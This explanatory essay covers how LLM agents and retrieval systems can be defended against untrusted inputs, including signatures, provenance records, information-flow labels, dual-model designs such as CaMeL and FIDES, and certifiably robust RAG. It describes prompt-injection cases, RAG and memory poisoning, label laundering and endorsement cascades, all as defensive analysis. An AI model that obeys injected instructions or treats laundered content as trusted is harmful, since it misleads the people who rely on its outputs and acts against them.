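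The Nikon camera signed a picture that it should have rejected, so Horshack did not need to break the cryptography. Nikon's certificate was genuine and the signature matched the file. The camera broke Clark and Wilson's rule C5 because it accepted an input it could not handle.

Revoking a camera's certificate also cannot separate its genuine photographs from its false ones. Under C2PA's rules, software checks whether the certificate was valid at the time of signing, so a false photograph with a trusted time-stamp from before the revocation would seem to pass, while a genuine one without a time-stamp might not.

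Signatures protect best against someone who changes a document after its author releases it, or who poses as the author. They protect much less against a malicious author. Most injected instructions on the web come from site operators themselves, who could sign the pages that contain them.

### When a model rewrites signed sources

Suppose all ten reports on the pump arrive with valid signatures. The model's brief is a new text, so it doesn't match any of the reports' hashes, and their signatures don't apply to it. They shouldn't apply, because none of the ten authors has approved the brief.

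When a hospital's software summarizes ten signed reports in a brief, it can write a new credential that names the reports as ingredients and sign it with the hospital's key. Anyone who receives the brief can confirm which reports the software listed and that they had valid signatures. But a brief that reversed the meaning of every report could carry the same list. Cryptographers can prove that a few simple edits to photographs, such as cropping, were made as declared, but checking a summary requires someone to compare each claim with the source it cites.

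PROV, a vocabulary that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013, can describe the rewriting in more detail. It has three basic terms, connected by a handful of relations. An entity is a thing, such as a document. An activity happens over a period and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or program that bears some responsibility.

| PROV relation | Meaning | In the pump example |
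|---|---|---|
| used | An activity made use of an entity. | The summarising run used the technician's report. |
| wasGeneratedBy | An activity produced an entity. | The run produced the brief. |
| wasAssociatedWith | An agent had a responsible part in an activity. | The summarising software carried out the run. |
| actedOnBehalfOf | One agent acted for another. | The software acted for the hospital. |
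| wasDerivedFrom | One entity came from another by changing it or building on it. | The brief draws on the technician's report. |

PROV distinguishes use from derivation. A brief doesn't necessarily derive from every report used in the run that produced it, since the model may have read the technician's warning and left it out. The hospital's software can reliably record which reports it put into the prompt, but it has no comparable way to record which of them shaped the brief, because every token of the prompt can affect every token of the answer. To be accurate, the record would often have to say only that the run used a report.

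PROV does not require signatures, and anyone can write a false PROV record. The hospital would need to sign its records or keep them in a log that nobody can rewrite, as Clark and Wilson's rule C4 requires. These records are most useful after something has gone wrong. If the hospital learns that the competitor's story was false, it can find every brief whose run used that report and withdraw or redo it. With signed model weights, the hospital could also record which model ran, provided it could prove that the run used those weights.

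### The European duty to mark AI-generated content

European Union law requires a much simpler record. Under Article 50(2) of the AI Act, providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output so that software can detect it as artificial. Weil, Gotshal & Manges' *Code Of Practice On Transparency Of AI-Generated Content* (2026) notes an exception for systems that only assist with editing or do not substantially change their input. A system that condenses ten reports into a one-page brief probably changes its input too much to qualify.

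*EU announces new rules on AI transparency* (Dent, 2026) reported that the transparency rules became enforceable in August 2026. For the marking duty, *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026) described a proposal to give providers already on the market until 2 December 2026, and BriefTea's *EU forces AI firms to label synthetic content from today* also gives 2 December as the starting date.

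The European Commission published the final voluntary code of practice for these duties in June 2026. Once the Commission and the AI Board, a body of national representatives, have endorsed the code, signatories can use it to show that they comply, though Garina points out that it does not guarantee compliance. Companies that do not sign have the same legal duties and must show compliance some other way.

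National Law Review's *AI-Generated Content in the European Union* reports that the first draft of the code required several layers of marking for all content, while the final version requires only one for free-form text that cannot carry metadata. The final version also makes provenance information optional, so a provider can follow the code and mark a summary as AI-generated without recording which documents went into it.

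The mark would also barely help the hospital sort its ten reports. The competitor could write the false report by hand, so it would need no mark, and the technician might ask a chatbot to tidy up a true one. A rule that gave less weight to marked text would then favour the false report.

### Do language models use what they know about a source?

The hospital's software could check every signature and tell the model which organisation signed each report. This would improve the brief only if the model gave that information suitable weight. Models do respond to names, but the AI reviewers' preference for prestigious institutions is not well judged.

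Several experiments from 2026 isolate the effect of a source's identity or presentation. One paper, *Whose Facts Win?*, gives models conflicting but equally plausible facts from different kinds of source, including newspapers, governments and social media. A consistent preference therefore suggests that the source influenced the choice. The experiments test the effects of both a source's general standing and what third parties say about it. Third-party statements are closer to what the hospital would be adding.

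*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tests models with numerical estimates instead of competing facts. A model reads a group conversation in which four sources estimate the same quantity, then gives its own estimate. The experimenters vary one source's message across six levels of presentation, some with impossible statistics. One message claims a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide from a sample of 2,400. For most percentages, a sample of that size gives an interval two to four points wide, so a reader who knows some statistics should trust the source less because of its claimed precision. The experimenters also vary whether the source discloses a conflict of interest, whether it appears as an authority, and how many of the other three sources agree with it.

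The study measures the model's reliance on that source with a Source Preference Index:

$$\text{SPI} = \frac{\hat{y} - c}{a - c}$$

Here $a$ is the source's estimate, $c$ is the average of the other estimates it differs from, and $\hat{y}$ is the model's answer. Suppose the other reports give an average pump failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the technician estimates 9 in 1,000, and the model answers 3 in 1,000. The index is then $(3-1)/(9-1) = 0.25$. It would be 0 if the model ignored the technician and 1 if the model adopted the technician's figure.

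A low score is right for the competitor's fabrication but wrong for the technician's discovery, even though both disagree with everyone else, so no score is correct in every case. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026), a benchmark for the cues that models use when evidence conflicts, does not treat sensitivity to those cues as a measure of factual correctness. It also warns that people could use misleading descriptions of sources to steer a model's judgement.

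That warning matters for signatures because a model reads a description of a source as text, like everything else in its prompt. The competitor can begin a post with "Verified report from a university hospital", the same words that the hospital's software would write after checking a real signature. The software therefore has to keep the results of its checks outside the prompt, where documents cannot imitate them.

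### Signatures on the ten reports

Most of the ten reports could carry some kind of signature. The trade magazines could attach credentials to their articles. Reports emailed by other hospitals would normally have DKIM signatures from those hospitals' domains. A forum could sign its pages, but this would show only that the forum had published a post under a certain username. The competitor's story would pass that check, and the competitor could also register a harmless-sounding domain and send signed email from it.

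The technician might be the one without a signature, since someone who reports a dangerous fault without an employer's permission has good reason to use an anonymous account. If the purchasing office accepted only reports from hospitals whose signatures it could check, it would keep out the competitor's post and quite possibly the technician's warning too.

With signatures on the rest, the office would know which organisation had released each text and that nobody had altered it since. It still would not know whether the pump is safe, but if the warning arrived with another hospital's signature, someone could telephone that hospital, ask for the pump's serial number and find out whether anyone else had seen the fault.

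## Labels that follow untrusted data, and when they may be removed

The hospital's software can store the result of each signature check as an integrity label, which marks how trusted the report's source is, and carry that label through every later step. This technique is called information-flow control, and Dorothy Denning set out its standard mathematical form in 1976. Its central rule is that a result is only as trusted as its least trusted input.

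The simplest version has two labels, T for trusted and U for untrusted. If the inputs carry the labels $\ell_1$ to $\ell_n$, the result gets

$$\ell(\text{result}) = \ell_1 \sqcup \ell_2 \sqcup \dots \sqcup \ell_n$$

where $\sqcup$ picks the less trusted of two labels, so that $T \sqcup T = T$ and $T \sqcup U = U$. Biba's low-water mark follows the same rule for whole programs and files. Information-flow control applies it to single values, so an email's sender address can be trusted while its body is not. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, also describe a more detailed label that lists everyone who could have written a piece of data. Combining two pieces merges their lists. Most systems keep a second label for secrecy, which says who may read the data.

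In the pump example, a single report from the forum makes the whole brief untrusted. The email that carries the brief becomes untrusted too, and so does any order an assistant drafts after reading it. Researchers call this spread "label creep" (*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, 2026). If the hospital lets only trusted data trigger a payment, label creep soon stops the assistant from paying for anything.

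In an ordinary program such as payroll, a label tracker can determine that someone's pay depends on the hours-worked field and not on the comments field. Nobody can yet trace influence through a language model this reliably. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this an open problem and says that, for now, a system can only assume that a model's output carries the labels of all its inputs.

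Siddiqui and colleagues have proposed a partial remedy, which Costa and colleagues summarise. The method identifies which messages influenced a response and has the model generate the response again from those messages alone. The new response is about as useful as the original and may qualify for a more trusted label. This would help if the forum post had no bearing on the brief, but not if the post contained the technician's warning, because the brief ought to reflect that warning.

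*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) warns that labels can also get lost when agents paraphrase and combine what they read. The safe response is to treat everything derived from untrusted text as untrusted, but this brings back label creep.

### Why the labels stay outside the model

The competitor could imitate a label in the prompt as easily as the result of a signature check, and training the model to respect labels would not prevent this. Bhattarai and Vu of Los Alamos National Laboratory generalize the problem in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026). They claim that for any system that puts instructions and untrusted text into one stream of tokens and tells them apart only by their content, some text has a nonzero probability of making the model treat data as an instruction.

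Bhattarai and Vu's proof is a short sketch. Because the system judges text by its content, an attacker who controls the content can imitate whatever the system looks for. The result doesn't depend on how any particular model works, and it doesn't show how often an attack would succeed. Even a model that failed once in a billion attempts would be consistent with the theorem. Bhattarai and Vu accept that training can reduce attacks a great deal, but argue that it cannot guarantee protection against someone who is free to choose the text.

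A separate program would label each piece of text according to the channel it arrived on, whatever the text says. Older computer systems solved similar problems this way. A processor checks the permissions for a part of memory to decide whether it may run the bytes stored there, without inspecting the bytes themselves. Databases began accepting commands and user input through separate channels after years of attacks in which people typed commands into web forms.

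Someone still has to decide which channels deserve trust. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns that authentication must not confer trust automatically, so a valid signature on the competitor's email should not change its label from U.

### One model plans and another reads

In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed the dual-LLM pattern as a way to keep an agent useful despite label creep. The pattern divides the work between two language models and an ordinary program. Suppose someone in the purchasing office asks an assistant to summarise the ten reports and email the brief to a colleague.

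1. The planning model receives the request and a list of tools, but none of the reports. It decides to fetch the reports, have them summarised and send the result.
2. The program fetches the reports, labels them untrusted and stores them under names such as "report 9". The planning model sees only the names.
3. The program gives the reports to the reading model, which has no tools. The reading model writes the brief, and the program stores that under a name too, with the label U.
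4. The planning model asks the program to send "brief" to the colleague's address. It still hasn't seen a word of the brief.
5. The program checks the labels against the hospital's policy. The decision to send an email and the address both came from the user's request, so they are trusted. If the policy accepts an untrusted message body, the program sends the email.

Suppose the competitor's post contains a command for the assistant to forward the hospital's contracts to an outside address. The reading model may well obey, but it can't send anything, and the planning model never reads the command. The post can still affect the brief. Costa and colleagues give an example in which an email instructs the reading model to produce an empty summary, which the planning model would send as planned. Costa and colleagues note that a stricter policy could also require the message body to be trusted,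 but this would block an accurate summary of the same emails.

### CaMeL and FIDES

In CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025), the planning model writes a complete program from the user's request. An interpreter then runs the program, keeps labels on every value, and checks a policy before each tool call. Untrusted text cannot add a step because the model writes all the steps before anything reads that text.

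FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, plans one step at a time. After each tool call, its program compares the label of the result with the label of everything the planning model has seen so far. It hides a piece of the result only if showing it would make the planning model's context less trusted. In a list of emails, for example, the planning model might see the dates, with names such as "email 1 body" in place of the text. FIDES can also let the planning model open a hidden value, but this makes the model's context untrusted, and the policy then blocks any later action that requires a trusted context.

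Both teams tested their systems on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in office software, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack. It has 97 user tasks and 36 attacks, which plant instructions in the data that the agent reads. Using OpenAI's GPT-4o, an ordinary agent without label checks allowed 152 successful attacks by Costa and colleagues' count. FIDES allowed 21 when they switched its policy checks off and none when they switched them on. The ordinary agent also allowed none once it had to pass the same checks, but then it could do much less. These are the percentages of tasks that each agent completed when nobody was attacking it:

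| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no label checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary, with label checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with label checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Averaged over the four settings, the checks cut the ordinary agent's task completion rate from 84% to 42%, and FIDES recovered only 8 points of that loss. FIDES did worse than the ordinary agent on travel tasks, where policies allow most tools to act on untrusted data and GPT-4o often mishandled the hidden values. Switching to OpenAI's o1, which reasons better, raised the travel figure to 68%. Some of the remaining failures would persist with any model because those tasks ask the agent to do what an untrusted file says.

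The perfect security score depends on how Costa and colleagues assigned the labels. They marked a field untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, which a hospital could not do without knowing the attacks in advance. One banking task asks the agent to change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. The agent looked only at the amounts, which were labeled trusted, judged a large one suspicious and changed the password. This complied with the policy, but anyone who sends money to an account chooses the amount, so a stranger could have caused the password change with a large enough transfer.

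Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, independently reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks with two newer models. With its policy checks off, CaMeL completed 67% of tasks with one model and 71% with the other, and turning the checks on reduced both figures to 37.5%. With only 16 tasks, the margins of error are more than 20 points either way, but a drop of this size is consistent with the ordinary agent's results in Costa and colleagues' tests.

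The same reruns suggest that most of the protection comes from separating the two models. Even with the policy checks off, only 5 of 622 completed attack runs succeeded. In about two thirds of the task-attack pairings, the attack needs a tool that the plan would never use, such as a payment tool when the request is to summarise recent transactions. However, AgentDojo's attacks date from 2024, before CaMeL existed, so the results are weak evidence of how well CaMeL would resist an attacker who has studied it.

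Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's labels. In one example, a program marks a customer as rich, then removes the mark if the bank balance is low. CaMeL changes a value's label only when it runs a line that changes the value. If the balance is high, the program skips the line that removes the mark, so the mark stays labeled public even though it now reveals something about the balance. The integrity labels also have a gap, because CaMeL treats a sentence as trusted when a program builds it by inserting untrusted text into a template. A template as plain as "Here is the brief:" could therefore remove the untrusted label from everything the ten reports contributed.

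Their remedy is a small programming language, the LLMbda calculus, in which every operation passes labels on. They proved that a result can depend only on inputs whose labels allow it, except that untrusted or secret data may still affect whether a program finishes. The proof covers programs that a language model writes while the system is running, and proof-checking software has verified it. *Language-Based Agent Control* gets a similar effect from an existing language, Haskell. Before an agent's program runs, the compiler rejects it if it breaks the rules. The paper reports that this approach completed more AgentDojo tasks than CaMeL. On the Slack tasks with the policies on, it led by one task, 8 of 21 against 7, according to Garby and colleagues.

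### Labels on stored notes

Labels also need to persist in an agent's memory. Suppose the assistant reads the competitor's post and saves a note, in its own words, that this pump has a history of motor faults. Months later, someone else asks which pump to buy. The assistant finds the note, which looks like its own conclusion.

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* calls this laundering and describes three ways to do it. The agent can paraphrase untrusted text, as it did in the note. A trusted tool can repeat the text, as when the hospital's own search service returns a passage from the post. An attacker can plant the same claim in several places, so it seems to have wide support. Defences that check a note's wording, or a record of which text it came from, can miss all three.

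The paper's system records an item's origin when the item is written, using the channel it came from and never its text. Anything derived from an untrusted item stays untrusted, including the agent's own notes and the output of a trusted tool that received untrusted input. In tests with eight current models, laundering succeeded up to 68% of the time against existing types of defence and never against this system. However, the same author designed both the benchmark and the winning system, and the versions of CaMeL and FIDES in the comparison were imitations built on the assumption that nobody had tampered with the memory.

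The paper also uses software to check all 3,270 reachable states of a small model of the system with three stored items and at most two sessions. An untrusted item never triggers an important action without proper approval in any of these states. A further argument, partly by hand, extends this result to any number of items. The result depends on the labels being correct at the start, so a compromised channel that still counts as trusted would defeat it.

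Many storage systems can also show whether anyone has altered an entry. That would not help with the note about the pump, since nobody altered it after the assistant saved it. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* adds that harmful entries are hard to remove once an agent has passed them to others.

### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

The two-model design works best when the plan doesn't depend on the data. Costa and colleagues define this precisely. Let $S(d)$ be the set of action sequences that complete a task when the data turns out to be $d$. The task is data-independent if at least one sequence works for all possible data:

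$$\bigcap_{d} S(d) \neq \varnothing$$

Summarising the reports and emailing the brief is a data-independent task, since the same steps work whatever the reports contain. "Cancel our order if any report describes a dangerous fault" is data-dependent, because the next step depends on the contents of the reports, which the planning model isn't allowed to read. In AgentDojo, about 43% of the Slack and banking tasks are data-dependent, compared with no more than 10% of the others.

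*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* concludes that strict separation makes data-dependent tasks impossible, so a system needs an endorsement channel through which some untrusted values can become trusted. The paper studies agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. In one benchmark, its agent completed 86.2% of tasks with an endorsement channel, while a version of CaMeL for the same kind of agent, which mostly has to ask the user instead, completed 18.5%. No attack succeeded against the agent with the channel. Another benchmark, AgentDyn, uses tasks that change as the agent works. CaMeL completed none of them, according to the AgentDyn results cited in *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026).

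The evidence from banking is less dramatic. Garby and colleagues built an agent that may endorse values only if it writes the endorsement into its program before it reads any untrusted data. With one model, the agent completed 75% of the banking tasks with endorsement and 62.5% without it. With another, it completed 65% and 54%. These differences are well within the margins of error. The tasks themselves are better evidence for endorsement, because three of the 16 require the agent to read a file and act on what it says, which no agent can do under these rules without endorsing something from the file.

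### Four ways to endorse a value

An endorsement needs a test, because removing the label on request would defeat its purpose. Recent systems use four kinds.

| Test | When the label comes off | Example at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed validator | The value matches something a program already expects. | A supplier's account number matches the one in the hospital's register. |
| Narrow type | The value is one of a few permitted answers. | A model answers yes or no to "Does this report describe a fault?" |
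| User confirmation | A person approves the exact value. | A buyer approves an account number on the screen. |
| Independent parties | At least two trusted sources support the value. | The register and the supplier's bank both confirm the account number. |

**Fixed validators.** The agent in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* uses validators that compare a value with an expectation. In one example, the user asks for a Python package that prints coloured text, and the agent finds the name "termcolor" in a forum post. A component that hasn't seen the post lists the expected names, perhaps from what the planning model learned in training. An ordinary program then checks whether "termcolor" is on the list. Whoever wrote the post can make the check fail but cannot get an unlisted name past it. The method needs an expectation to compare with, so it would fail for a package released last week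 or a pump fault that nobody has described.

*Language-Based Agent Control* uses a different kind of validator. Its example agent compiles bibliographies, and the programmer wants every entry to come from the database DBLP. Only the function that fetches entries from DBLP can produce a value of the type "trusted entry", and the function that writes to the file accepts only that type. The agent can sort and select entries, but any program that would write an invented one is rejected before it runs. This rule makes the entries authentic, but they may still contain mistakes from DBLP itself.

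**Narrow types.** A yes/no answer carries one bit of information, and a choice among $n$ answers carries at most $\log_2 n$ bits. Costa and colleagues suggest that a policy might accept such answers from untrusted text, since an attacker who controls one bit cannot use it to write an instruction. For example, a reading model asked whether an email requests a meeting could only answer yes or no, whatever else the email told it to do. The planning model would then decide whether to create a calendar entry. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their AgentDojo tests, so its effect on attacks there is unknown.

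One bit can still do harm if the plan depends on it. A "yes" to "Does any report describe a dangerous fault?" could cancel the hospital's order, which is what the competitor wants. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* makes this objection and also points out that when a task needs an address or a name, the attacker's value can have the same type as the right one. In one of its test cases, a Reddit post sends the agent to a different software repository, whose address has much the same form as the right one.

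**User confirmation.** PerMIT, the memory system that Jiang and colleagues designed, puts a gate between untrusted memory and the planning model. The gate shows the user the exact value, its source and the original request. The team proved two properties and checked the core of both proofs by software. Every value that reaches a sensitive tool is either something the user typed or something the user approved, character for character, for that tool. The other property concerns the agent's behaviour. Take two runs, $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$, that start alike and receive the same input from the user, while their untrusted data may differ in any way. If the gate displays the same things and receives the same decisions in both, the agent does the same things in both:

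$$\mathrm{DT}(\rho_1) = \mathrm{DT}(\rho_2) \implies \mathrm{Beh}(\rho_1) = \mathrm{Beh}(\rho_2)$$

Here $\mathrm{DT}$ is the full record of what the gate displayed and what the user decided, and $\mathrm{Beh}$ is the sequence of the agent's operations, tool calls and replies. Hidden text can therefore affect the agent only by changing something the user had a chance to see.

An approval may cover more than the user expects. Someone who approves an account number for one payment has approved it for later payments too, because the approval covers the value and the tool but not the purpose or the amount. Users who face many requests also start to approve them without looking, which security researchers call confirmation fatigue. PerMIT is meant to reduce this work by counting approvals from different people. Once enough people have approved an item, others can use it without checking it.

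A language model can also replace the user at the gate. No attack succeeded against this setup in PerMIT's tests on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which an attacker plants text in one session and triggers it in a later one. But the model then has to judge text that an attacker may have written. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* rejects this option because a value can contain text meant to persuade the model, such as a package name that includes the words "this is the right package". PerMIT's result on one benchmark doesn't settle the disagreement, because the benchmark's attackers may not have tried to persuade the model.

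**Independent parties.** The memory-poisoning paper lets an untrusted value drive an important action if at least two independent trusted parties support it, or if the user authorises that action. This user authorisation is stricter than PerMIT's because it covers one tool, value and amount and works only once. Copies of a claim on different web pages don't count as support, because none of the pages is a trusted party. An attacker would have to corrupt two parties, such as a company register and a bank. Requiring two parties suits facts that several institutions record, but not a fault that only one technician has seen.

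### When one endorsement leads to another

Endorsement becomes riskier when agents write programs, because a program can contain endorsements of its own. The LLMbda calculus partly guards against this by labeling running code as well as data. An endorsement cannot make a value more trusted than the code performing the endorsement, so if an agent builds a program from text on an untrusted web page, the endorsements in that program have no effect.

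The safeguard fails if something has already endorsed the web page. Suppose the hospital's assistant endorses a supplier's ordering instructions and then writes a program from them. The program counts as trusted, so it can endorse a bank account number from an email. The number then becomes trusted because the user accepted the supplier's instructions, even though nobody considered the number itself. Garby and colleagues call such a chain of endorsements a cascade.

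Garby and colleagues propose to stop cascades with "robust endorsement". The system marks each value it endorses, along with everything derived from that value, and refuses to endorse anything already marked. It must also prevent programs written by a model from using unrestricted endorsement, because the account number in the example comes from a separate email and carries no mark. Garby and colleagues have not yet stated formally what the method guarantees. The method would not restrict their banking agent, which never endorses a value that depends on an earlier endorsement.

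*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* uses the same term for an older, different requirement, that a value must not influence the test it has to pass. A system could meet either requirement while violating the other. For example, a user who approves whatever appears on the screen may never approve anything twice, but a persuasive value can still influence the approval.

Attacks on Garby and colleagues' agent succeeded in only 2 of the 1,296 attacked runs, and neither requirement would have prevented those two. In both, the user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The agent endorsed the account number once, as its plan required. CaMeL's developers had encountered the same attack and excluded it from the threats they meant to stop.

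### What the rules leave unprotected

*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, by Qu and colleagues, includes CaMeL, but not FIDES, in its comparison of defences. It rates CaMeL "full" for ensuring that the agent acts only on the user's instructions and that data reaches a tool only if the policy allows it. "Full" is supposed to mean provable, so these ratings seem too generous. CaMeL has no proof that its labels are sound, and the gaps that Garby and colleagues found are failures of label soundness.

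CaMeL assumes tool integrity, which requires each tool to do only what it is described as doing, but doesn't provide it. It doesn't provide judgement integrity either, because its rules apply to tool calls, and a document can distort the model's assessment without causing a call that the user didn't ask for. Detectors that remove injected instructions can help a little, but only when an explicit instruction causes the distortion.

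The purchasing brief has the same weakness. Suppose the competitor's post contains no commands, only a confident account of a fault that doesn't exist, and the reading model makes it the main point of the brief. The user asked for a brief, the email goes to the address the user gave, and no secret leaves the hospital, so the email doesn't violate a policy that accepts an untrusted message body.

Several of these systems exempt answers from their checks. FIDES treats replies to the user as harmless and checks only tool calls, though its design would allow checks on replies too. The agent in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* follows the same policy. The memory-poisoning paper lets untrusted notes appear in answers with their origin attached, and reports that this reduces biased answers but doesn't eliminate them. In AgentDojo, Costa and colleagues did not count attacks that changed only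 the text of an answer, since their policies don't cover them. Exempting answers is reasonable for an agent that sends payments. It is harder to justify for a summariser, because the answer is its whole product and the purchasing office will act on it.

The hospital could instead require a trusted label on the brief before the purchasing office relies on it, but some test would then have to endorse a page of free text. A validator has no expected brief to compare it with, and free text does not fit a narrow type. A buyer could approve the exact wording, but "trusted" in PerMIT means only that the user authorised the text, and the buyer would have to read the ten reports to know whether the wording was fair. The remaining option is to deliver the brief labelled as untrusted. It will carry that label as long as one of the ten reports comes from an open forum, whether or not anyone has tried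 to manipulate the brief.

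## Limiting how far any one source can change the answer

The hospital may have to leave the untrusted label on a brief that draws on an open forum, but it can limit how much any one post changes the brief. One method is to have the model answer from each report separately and combine the answers by a fixed rule. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes RobustRAG, the first such system with a mathematical guarantee (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation).

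### One vote for each report

Suppose the competitor has now planted two reports of a nonexistent battery fault, while the technician's true warning is about the pump's alarm. The other seven reports describe a working pump. The purchasing office asks which fault the pump has, if any, and the model chooses from a short list of answers.

1. The software retrieves the ten reports.
2. It puts each report in its own prompt with the question, so the model answers ten times and sees one report each time.
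3. An ordinary program counts the answers and returns the most common one.

Seven reports yield "no fault", two yield "battery fault" and one yields "alarm fault", so the result is "no fault". To change it, the competitor would have to take over some of the seven honest reports. Each one that switches from "no fault" to "battery fault" cuts the lead by two votes. Two switches leave the result standing, 5 to 4, and three overturn it, 4 to 5. If the leading answer has $a$ votes and the runner-up has $b$, changes to any $k'$ reports cannot overturn the result as long as

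$$a - b > 2k'.$$

The hospital counts the votes after any attack has happened, but the inequality also works backward from that count. If "no fault" wins by seven votes to two, and at most two of the ten reports are corrupt, it would also have won had the corrupt reports been honest.

The guarantee depends only on the code that separates the prompts and counts the answers, not on the model. In Clark and Wilson's terms, only that code has to be certified. Hidden text in a report can take over the model completely but control only one vote, because the other nine prompts don't contain that text. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the question, the model's weights and every detail of the defence.

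However, the vote also discards the technician's warning, which is what the purchasing office most needs to know. Any rule that guarantees no single report can change the answer, whatever it contains, would also prevent the technician's report from changing it. This guarantee covers relevant additions as well as irrelevant ones, whereas judgement integrity required only that irrelevant ones make no difference.

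### The attack behind the method

RobustRAG was a response to attacks such as *PoisonedRAG* (2024). That attack added only five malicious texts per target question to a database of millions, and it produced the attacker's chosen answer 90% of the time.

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) claims that this attack works only when more of the retrieved texts are poisoned than contain the correct answer. But in *RAGSentinel*, Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) placed a single poisoned document among ten, and systems without a defence gave the attacker's answer to between 32% and 61% of questions. The two findings are compatible if few of the other nine documents contained the correct answer.

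### What RobustRAG certifies

Counting is harder when the model answers in its own words, because a program can't easily match "Everest" with "the highest mountain is Everest". RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword at most once per answer, and drops keywords whose counts fall below a threshold. The model then writes a final answer from the remaining keywords, with no documents in its input.

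To certify such an answer, a program works out which keywords an attacker could push over the threshold. It generates the model's answer for every combination of them and takes the worst. If there are too many combinations to try, it certifies nothing.

With Xiang and colleagues' settings for short answers, a keyword needs to appear in two out of ten answers. In the pump example, "battery" would meet this threshold and "alarm" would not, so this version protects the hospital from one planted report but not from two that agree.

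For longer texts, RobustRAG can also combine the model's predictions token by token. The model predicts the next token from each document separately, and RobustRAG adds up the probabilities. No document can add more than 1 to any token's total, so an attacker with $k'$ documents can close a gap of at most $k'$. If the leading token isn't far enough ahead, RobustRAG uses the token the model would have chosen without any documents.

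These results are for Llama 2, an early open model, with ten documents. The certified figures hold no matter what an attacker writes in one added document.

| Task | No defence, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions on news | 79% | 78% | 69% |
| Short answers on news | 61% | 64% | 34% |
| Short answers on general knowledge | 57% | 56% | 31% |
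| Biographies, graded out of 100 | 71.8 | 62.2 | 46.4 |

The short answers and biographies use keywords. Xiang and colleagues tested 100 questions per task and 50 biographies, so small differences in the table mean little. They also needed clean documents and the correct answers to compute the certified column. A hospital can check the winning answer's lead in a plain vote, but it could not certify that an answer to a new question is correct.

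With another model, Mistral 7B, certified accuracy on the multiple-choice questions stayed above 50% with three added documents out of ten. It fell from 71% to 59% if the attacker could alter any one existing document instead of adding one. In tests with actual attacks, RobustRAG cut the attacks' success rate from over 90% to about 10%. It took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long to answer as a system without a defence.

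The biography figure is a much weaker guarantee than the others. Another language model graded the biographies, and the certified score is the lowest grade for any text that the attacker could cause, averaged over the 50 people. Xiang and colleagues estimated some of the scores for token-by-token biographies from a sample of the possible texts. An average of 46 out of 100 does not guarantee any particular sentence, so a biography could omit an important fact or include a false one that the grader missed.

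A one-page brief has the same problem, and the keyword threshold makes it worse. For biographies, a keyword had to appear in four answers out of ten. Ten reports are worth reading mostly because each may contain a detail that the others lack, and that threshold would remove most of those details. Xiang and colleagues say that long texts such as summaries still need work. They also leave unsolved the problem of answering questions that require facts from several documents, because the model sees only one document at a time.

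### Guarantees for the documents instead of the answer

More recent defences try to remove corrupt documents and then let the model read the rest together. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also begins with a separate answer from each document. A smaller model checks every pair of answers for contradictions, and a program finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other. If two sets are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked documents.

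ReliabilityRAG preserves much more of a long text than RobustRAG does. With GPT-4o-mini and no attack, its biographies scored 80.1, compared with 61.2 for RobustRAG and 81 for an undefended system. With injected instructions in the lowest-ranked of ten documents, the undefended system's score fell to 9.8, while ReliabilityRAG's fell only to 79.

The proof covers the choice of documents, not the text the model writes from them. It shows that if at most a fifth of the documents are corrupt and the contradiction checker makes few mistakes, the chance of a corrupt document getting through becomes very small as the number of documents grows. But the checker's rate of false alarms between honest answers must fall as documents are added, from below about 6% for eight honest documents to below about 0.6% for eighty. The checker Shen and colleagues used scored about 91% on a standard test, though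 that figure mixes false alarms with other errors.

The method also assumes that the attacker's answer contradicts the honest ones, which is reasonable when a question has one right answer. In a summary, a story about the pump's battery may not contradict a report that never mentions the battery, so the competitor's post could join the consistent set. If the reports do contradict each other, the method again favors the seven over the technician's lone warning.

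Preferring higher-ranked documents is also debatable. Shen and colleagues argue that more than two decades of work on search engines has made it hard to push a bad page to the top. Xiang and colleagues assume an attacker can manipulate the ranking, although the two papers share three authors. The argument for using rank is probably stronger for a major search engine than for a hospital's own search tool, which may rank pages only by how closely they resemble the question.

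*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee about a step further from the final answer. Its program forms many small combinations of documents and converts each into a list of numbers, as a retrieval system does with passages. It then finds the smallest region that contains more than half of these combinations and uses the combination at the centre. The proof limits how far corrupt documents can move this central point, but it does not limit how much the model's answer can change, and a small change such as adding the word "not" can reverse an answer.

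Ten documents form 45 pairs. Two corrupt documents leave 28 pairs clean, which is a majority, but three leave only 21, and the guarantee no longer applies. Tan and colleagues report 71% accuracy and a 1% attack success rate in a test with a fifth of the documents poisoned. Their defence is mainly for false documents, not injected instructions.

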